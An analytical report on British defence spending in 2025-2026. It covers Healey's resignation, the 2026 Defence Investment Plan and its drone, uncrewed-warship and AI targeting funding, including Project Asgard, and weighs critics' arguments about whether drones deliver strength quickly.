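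Sabbagh put the cost of reaching 3.5% at nearly £30 billion a year. The Institute for Government reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, put it at £40 billion in 2025/26 prices. The estimates may differ because they are based on different starting levels of spending or different sizes of the economy. Going from 2.6% to 3.5% would have cost about £25 billion given the size of the economy in 2024, so Sabbagh's figure is reasonable for the near term and probably low for 2035.

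These percentages are based on NATO's definition of defence spending, which includes military pensions and some peacekeeping, rather than on the MoD's budget. Under that definition, the UK spent £64.5 billion in 2024, while the MoD's own accounts showed £55 billion for 2023/24. MPs have complained before that governments met the old 2% target partly by reclassifying other spending as defence, and a minister could reach 3% in the same way without buying more drones.

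### Whether Sabbagh changed his mind

In 2025 Sabbagh thought raising spending slowly would do little harm, and in 2026 he blamed a crisis on the failure to match plans to money. These positions are compatible, because a government can raise spending slowly if it decides which programmes to drop or postpone. A tight budget makes those decisions more urgent, but in June 2025 ministers accepted every recommendation and put the decisions off. Sabbagh objects to this in his second article, and he could do so without wanting a larger budget.

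Sabbagh seems to have underestimated the damage that the contradiction he had spotted would do. In the first article he weighed slow spending against the chance of an attack. The damage came sooner and at home, as contracts were postponed and the Ministry of Defence was at odds with the Treasury.

Healey's account of the cause also differs from Sabbagh's. He wrote that cross-government work completed in January had "confirmed the scale of the challenge", and that the Treasury had then refused the money. If so, ministers had a good idea of the cost five months before he resigned, and the dispute from then on was about priorities. The years without a plan help to explain why the bill was so large and came as a shock, but not why Starmer declined to pay it in full once he knew about it.

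### The dispute over how much to spend

Barrons, one of the three reviewers, argued in *John Healey’s resignation highlights profound strategic failure in the UK government’s approach* (2026) that the review set out a ten-year programme but the country needed to be in a much better position within three to five years. He called the refusal to fund the review "a political choice" because the public sector spends about £1.3 trillion a year. His arithmetic is right, since £7 billion a year is about half of one per cent of that total. But much of the total goes on pensions, health care and debt interest, which no government can easily cut, and every department can say that its own request is small by comparison. Barrons also suggested private finance, which would provide money sooner, but repaying investors would use up part of later defence budgets.

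The Treasury's case rests on what the money would otherwise buy. LabourList's *Labour is strong on defence* (2026) warned of fewer hospitals and schools being built or repaired, less support for young people and poorer transport. When the government did find more money for the final plan, it took about £3.9 billion from energy and £2.4 billion from transport, according to a Transition Security Project analysis that Drone Wars UK cites.

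Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July and appointed Healey chancellor, so Healey soon faced the same choice from the Treasury's side. In August he declined to commit to 3% by 2030, as The Spectator Australia's *John Healey U-turns on defence spending* (2026) reported, and left the path to higher spending to a review in 2027. Although his critics can call this hypocrisy, it is also good evidence that the Treasury's difficulty was real, because few people in government had a stronger reason to find the money.

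Some critics reject the increase itself. Stuart Parkinson argues in *Budget confirms that huge rises in military spending are damaging action* that the government is funding the military at the expense of the world's poorest people and of action on climate change. According to a summary in Briefly's *Labour claims to be defending Britain from new threats*, the historian David Edgerton wrote in the Guardian that ministers had not shown why defence was a better use of money than, say, early childhood education. Supporters reply that a war with Russia would cost far more than preventing one. That is surely true, but it doesn't show how much each extra billion lowers the risk of war.

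Edgerton also saw the review as mostly a restatement of old policy. John Foreman, a former defence attaché in Moscow whom Sabbagh has quoted, agrees, although he thinks 2.6% inadequate. He wrote that the reviewers had reaffirmed almost all of the existing programme and left the new course to wait for money in the 2030s. The spending figures support this view. The review came with about £2 billion of new money for autonomous systems, or 7% of the £28 billion shortfall, so drones can explain very little of the shortfall. But they were more exposed to it than the submarines and frigates, because a department short of cash can more easily postpone a drone it has not yet ordered than a ship already under construction.

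## The 2026 investment plan and what has reached the forces

Keir Starmer launched the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026, nineteen days after Healey resigned. Dan Jarvis, Healey's successor, had spent two weeks reworking it to get new equipment into service sooner, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. Sabbagh wrote his analysis of the resignation before the plan came out, and the assessments of the plan below come from other people.

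The MoD's Defence Investment Plan sets out £298 billion of spending over the four years to March 2030. It puts the increase since the previous year's spending review at £15 billion, £1.5 billion more than the reported offer to Healey. AJ Bell's *UK PM hails "game-changing" investment as defence plan to be unveiled* had put the expected increase at about £14.5 billion. Without the £3.4 billion from moving possible costs off the department's books, the increase is about £11.6 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) called the settlement far short of the £28 billion that officials had reportedly wanted.

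To make room in its budget, the MoD dropped its planned Type 83 destroyer and will retire the army's Wildcat helicopters early, along with the oldest Chinooks. It also counted on efficiency savings, some of which it has not yet assigned to any programme. New projects will start only once the department's most senior official judges them affordable. The rule is sensible, but it may delay some plans for a long time.

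The settlement only partly addresses Healey's complaint about timing. Between 2026/27 and 2029/30, the capital budget, which funds equipment, grows by 30% before inflation. The day-to-day budget, which funds training to use that equipment, grows by only 7%. Knighton had told the Lords that the day-to-day budget worried him most.

### What the £5 billion buys

The MoD calls its "over £5 billion" for autonomous systems its largest ever investment in drones. The priced items add up to about £4.8 billion, and three more have no price. These are the larger ones:

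| Purpose | Sum over four years | Date promised |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed warships and the crewed ships to control them | at least £1.3 billion | first large uncrewed vessels by 2030 |
| Autonomous minehunting | £1.1 billion | not stated |
| Cheap expendable systems and weapons, mainly for the army | £400 million | £50 million of it within a year |
| Corvus, the army's new surveillance drones | £310 million | up to 24 by 2029 |
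| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310 million | opened June 2026 |
| Autonomous jets for the RAF | £300 million | a demonstrator flying by 2030 |
| Nyx, armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220 million | up to 24 by 2030 |
| Long-range one-way attack drones | at least £210 million | not stated |

About 60% of the itemised money goes to the navy. Expendable systems and one-way attack drones, which are closest to what Ukraine uses in bulk, get about an eighth. The whole £5 billion is less than 2% of planned defence spending and slightly less than the £5.4 billion for the RAF's existing Typhoon jets.

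In 2025 the government promised over £4 billion, including over £2 billion of new money. The 2026 plan's £5 billion is roughly £1 billion more, but the difference does not reliably measure new money because the two figures cover different periods. The 2025 promise covered the Parliament that began in July 2024, and the MoD will have spent some of it before the plan's four years started. The department does not say how much of the £5 billion is new.

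The MoD also counts individual programmes inconsistently. The £5 billion includes £1.1 billion for minehunting, but elsewhere in the plan the MoD describes only £90 million of minehunting money as additional. For Corvus, it counts only the £310 million of new investment in the programme's £450 million budget. If the rest of the minehunting money was already in earlier plans, at most about £4 billion of the total can be new.

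Promised funding for lasers and other directed energy weapons also seems to have shrunk. In 2025 the government announced nearly £1 billion over the Parliament, but the plan contains £490 million over four years. Spending before April 2026 may explain some of the difference.

The army keeps the review's three categories of equipment but not the suggested share for each. It promises only the "optimum balance", so nobody will be able to check whether it has reached the mix the reviewers thought necessary.

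### Uncrewed ships in place of a new destroyer

The navy's six Type 45 destroyers, which protect other ships from aircraft and missiles, begin to retire in 2035. The navy had planned to replace them with the Type 83, which never got beyond a concept. Instead it will build at least six Common Combat Vessels, crewed ships that control uncrewed ones, as Reuters' *UK Scraps Plans To Replace Destroyers With Focus On Drone Warships* (2026) reported.

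The new system divides a destroyer's work among several ships. An uncrewed Type 94 carries the radar that detects an incoming missile, the crew of the Common Combat Vessel control the response, and an uncrewed Type 91 carries the missiles to shoot it down. The navy also wants the Type 92 to listen for submarines and the Type 93, a very large underwater drone, to hunt them.

The equipment is spread out, so one hit won't necessarily disable the whole defence, and no one dies if a Type 91 is lost. But the parts must stay in contact. A destroyer with its radio links jammed can still fire at what its own radar detects, whereas an uncrewed missile ship may have nothing to aim at. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that despite experiments, the practical problems of operating large uncrewed vessels where an enemy is contesting the electromagnetic spectrum have not yet been solved.

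In *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*, Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, is concerned about the gap before the Common Combat Vessels arrive in the 2030s, during which ageing Type 45s must meet new threats. He adds that Ukraine designs and deploys drones faster than Britain can "currently contemplate". The MoD is upgrading the Type 45s, including against ballistic missiles. The Type 83 would not have closed this gap either, because it was also only an idea. Lee's point about speed is harder to answer, because the four-year plan funds only a prototype of the Type 91.

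### The targeting web and AI

The digital targeting web receives £1.8 billion over the four years. Rozouvan (2026) described this as additional funding in *UK DIP 2026*, but the government had already announced over £1 billion for the web in May 2025. A further £5.5 billion goes to the Digital Backbone.

The budget has grown, and the work is behind schedule. The reviewers wanted the full web in 2027, but the MoD's plan lists bringing it to full operating capability among the investments for 2030 to 2035. The MoD expects to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the backbone together in that period. A first usable version of the secret cloud was due later in 2026, about four years after the target date in the 2022 AI strategy.

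The plan allocates £300 million to four items specifically for AI. Of this, £100 million goes to Taskforce RAID, a team that reports to the head of the armed forces and works on problems such as planning and drone swarms for six to nine months at a time. That £100 million is the protected AI fund the reviewers had requested, and it comes to £25 million a year. Drone Wars UK puts military AI spending at over £5 billion, which presumably includes much larger programmes that use AI.

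### Project Asgard

Asgard is the army's part of the targeting web and the plan's best example of software that soldiers already use. Rozouvan lists its steps in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. A drone, a radar or a soldier detects something, and the software identifies it, ranks it against other targets and suggests a weapon. Someone then decides whether to attack and, if so, the weapon strikes.

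The British Army describes Asgard as a way to help soldiers make faster decisions. Soldiers still decide, but they assess a recommendation rather than the raw information.

The army took parts of Asgard to Estonia in May 2025 for a NATO exercise with more than 2,500 British soldiers. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* lists two one-way attack drones, the DART 250EW and the Helsing HX-2, among the equipment used with it. Janes reported Healey as saying that the MoD had developed and bought the systems in well under a year and had already deployed some of them in Estonia. That is very fast for the department. Soldiers used Asgard again in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. The plan adds £370 million to the roughly £100 million already spent.

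General Walker, the head of the army, said targeting that once took hours or even days now took "seconds or minutes". He was referring to the digital targeting chain, which ends before a shell or drone reaches its target. The army has not published timings from the trial or figures for how often the software identified targets correctly. An exercise is also an easier test than a war, in which the enemy jams radios and uses decoys.

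The claims about lethality are even less precise. The British Army wrote that Asgard "will make the Army ten times more lethal" over ten years. In the UK Government's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the MoD attributed the same increase to a combination of firepower, surveillance, autonomy, connectivity and data. The second version is more believable because faster targeting is of little use to a unit without munitions.

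Drone Wars UK objects to Asgard in principle because it sees the system as crossing a line into using AI for lethal targeting. It compares the targeting web with Lavender and other systems that Israel has used to produce targets quickly. The comparison fits Asgard's speed better than its intended use, since the army tested it for a battle against another army. But a system built to rank tanks as targets could later rank people, and the public descriptions of Asgard contain no rule against that.

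### Contracts, trials and equipment in service

Most of the £5 billion was still only a plan at the end of 2026. The army's largest known drone purchase of the year, announced in July, was £400 million for AR5 surveillance drones from Tekever. They replace Watchkeeper, which cost over £1 billion, crashed regularly and saw almost no service, according to Drone Wars UK.

The October 2026 Budget also contained £400 million for army drones. This is probably the Tekever contract, since Drone Wars UK was already citing the same sum for the AR5 on 1 September, but it could be the investment plan's £400 million for cheap expendable systems. Either way, the money would have been announced months earlier. The Tekever purchase falls within the £450 million for Corvus, so adding up the Corvus, Tekever and Budget figures could count the same drones three times.

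The orders for small drones were much smaller. Cawley (2026) reported in *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones* that the army bought the British-built drones in September for surveillance and training, including a 250-gram quadcopter. They cost an average of £16,000 each. The Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) says that soldiers "will receive" them, so it announced an order rather than a delivery. The ministry's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare kit* (2026) describes a further £25 million purchase in November. Together the two orders equal less than 1% of the £5 billion.

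Much of the work at sea was still experimental. In July the Royal Navy (2026) reported launching a strike drone from a ship under way, which it described as preparation for more experiments and "potential future deployment". Uncrewed boats are further along. The MoD is spending £120 million in 2026/27 on equipment for the Hormuz mission, including fast autonomous boats that track and identify threats.

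Army Technology reported that British forces had received over 7,900 uncrewed systems since July 2024, before the minister gave the figure of more than 8,000. Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones each month, according to the MoD, and at that rate the British total would last little more than a day. Britain is not fighting such a war, but over the same period it was aiming to supply 100,000 drones to Ukraine by April 2026, so it could clearly plan purchases on a far larger scale than it had for its own forces.

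Ten years after Britain ordered the RAF's new large drones, they were still not cleared to carry weapons. Britain ordered 16 Protectors in 2016 to replace the Reaper and had received nine by mid-2026, Drone Wars UK found through a freedom of information request. They were flying surveillance missions over the Middle East. The RAF had retired the Reaper in September 2025, so Britain had no large armed drone. The Protector's expected lifetime cost had doubled, from £704 million to £1.46 billion.

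The same group fought the MoD for a list of 32 drone programmes that the department had cited in 2023 as proof of heavy investment. Only seven had produced drones then in service, and one of those was a naval target and training drone. Some failures are normal when an army experiments with new technology, but the MoD had offered the list as evidence of "thousands of cutting edge" aircraft.

### Whether drones are a quick way to add strength

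The first argument for relying on drones is speed, since Ukrainian firms change theirs within weeks, while a warship takes many years to design and build. Few other purchases could add as much to a small army in a year. The £50 million that the army received for attack and interceptor drones over the next 12 months would buy about 3,000 at the average price of the September order, and simple attack drones may well cost less.

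Ministers make a similar argument about the navy. One said that uncrewed vessels could become a large part of a "1,000-ship navy" and were already proving useful on operations, according to Naval News' *Drones Can Underpin Real-world Ops Today and 1,000-ship Navy Tomorrow*. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the navy, argued that the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had exposed the vulnerability of traditional systems. Forces News' *1SL bets on Hybrid Navy* reported both his case and the doubts Professor David Blagden had raised with the Defence Committee about the hybrid fleet's deterrent value, weaknesses and cost.

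The argument from speed is convincing for small drones and boats, but most of the £5 billion goes to other things. The uncrewed warships, the autonomous jets and the armed drones for the Apaches are complex machines, much like conventional equipment, with target dates around 2030. They may still be good purchases, but they will not fill a gap in 2027. The plan also leaves the army's growth to 76,000 regular soldiers until after 2030.

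In RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), Matthew Savill, its director of military sciences, called the emphasis on drones "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" unless procurement and implementation are fast. Speed is the right test of the plan because the MoD is retiring some older equipment before the replacements exist. The army's Wildcats start to leave service in 2027, and the Nyx and Corvus drones meant to help cover for them are due by 2029 or 2030.

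Large drone orders were still scarce after the plan arrived. An expert told the Financial Times, in a comment republished in RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), that big drone contracts were still not coming through and that this was holding back production. The Tekever deal came later that month, but it is for sophisticated surveillance aircraft and does not help a factory that makes cheap attack drones. In late November, Martin (2026) was still asking in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare* why Britain was not producing more drones, and whether "internal battles" in the MoD were to blame.

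Citing Watchkeeper and Protector, Drone Wars UK makes the more radical argument that Britain should stop buying such weapons and spend the money on diplomacy, health and the climate. The group has strong evidence of the MoD's poor record of buying drones, but it does not show that drones fail when a competent buyer gets them to the front. Ukraine's experience is strong evidence against that claim. The MoD must now report to Parliament each year on what the plan has delivered, starting by July 2027.
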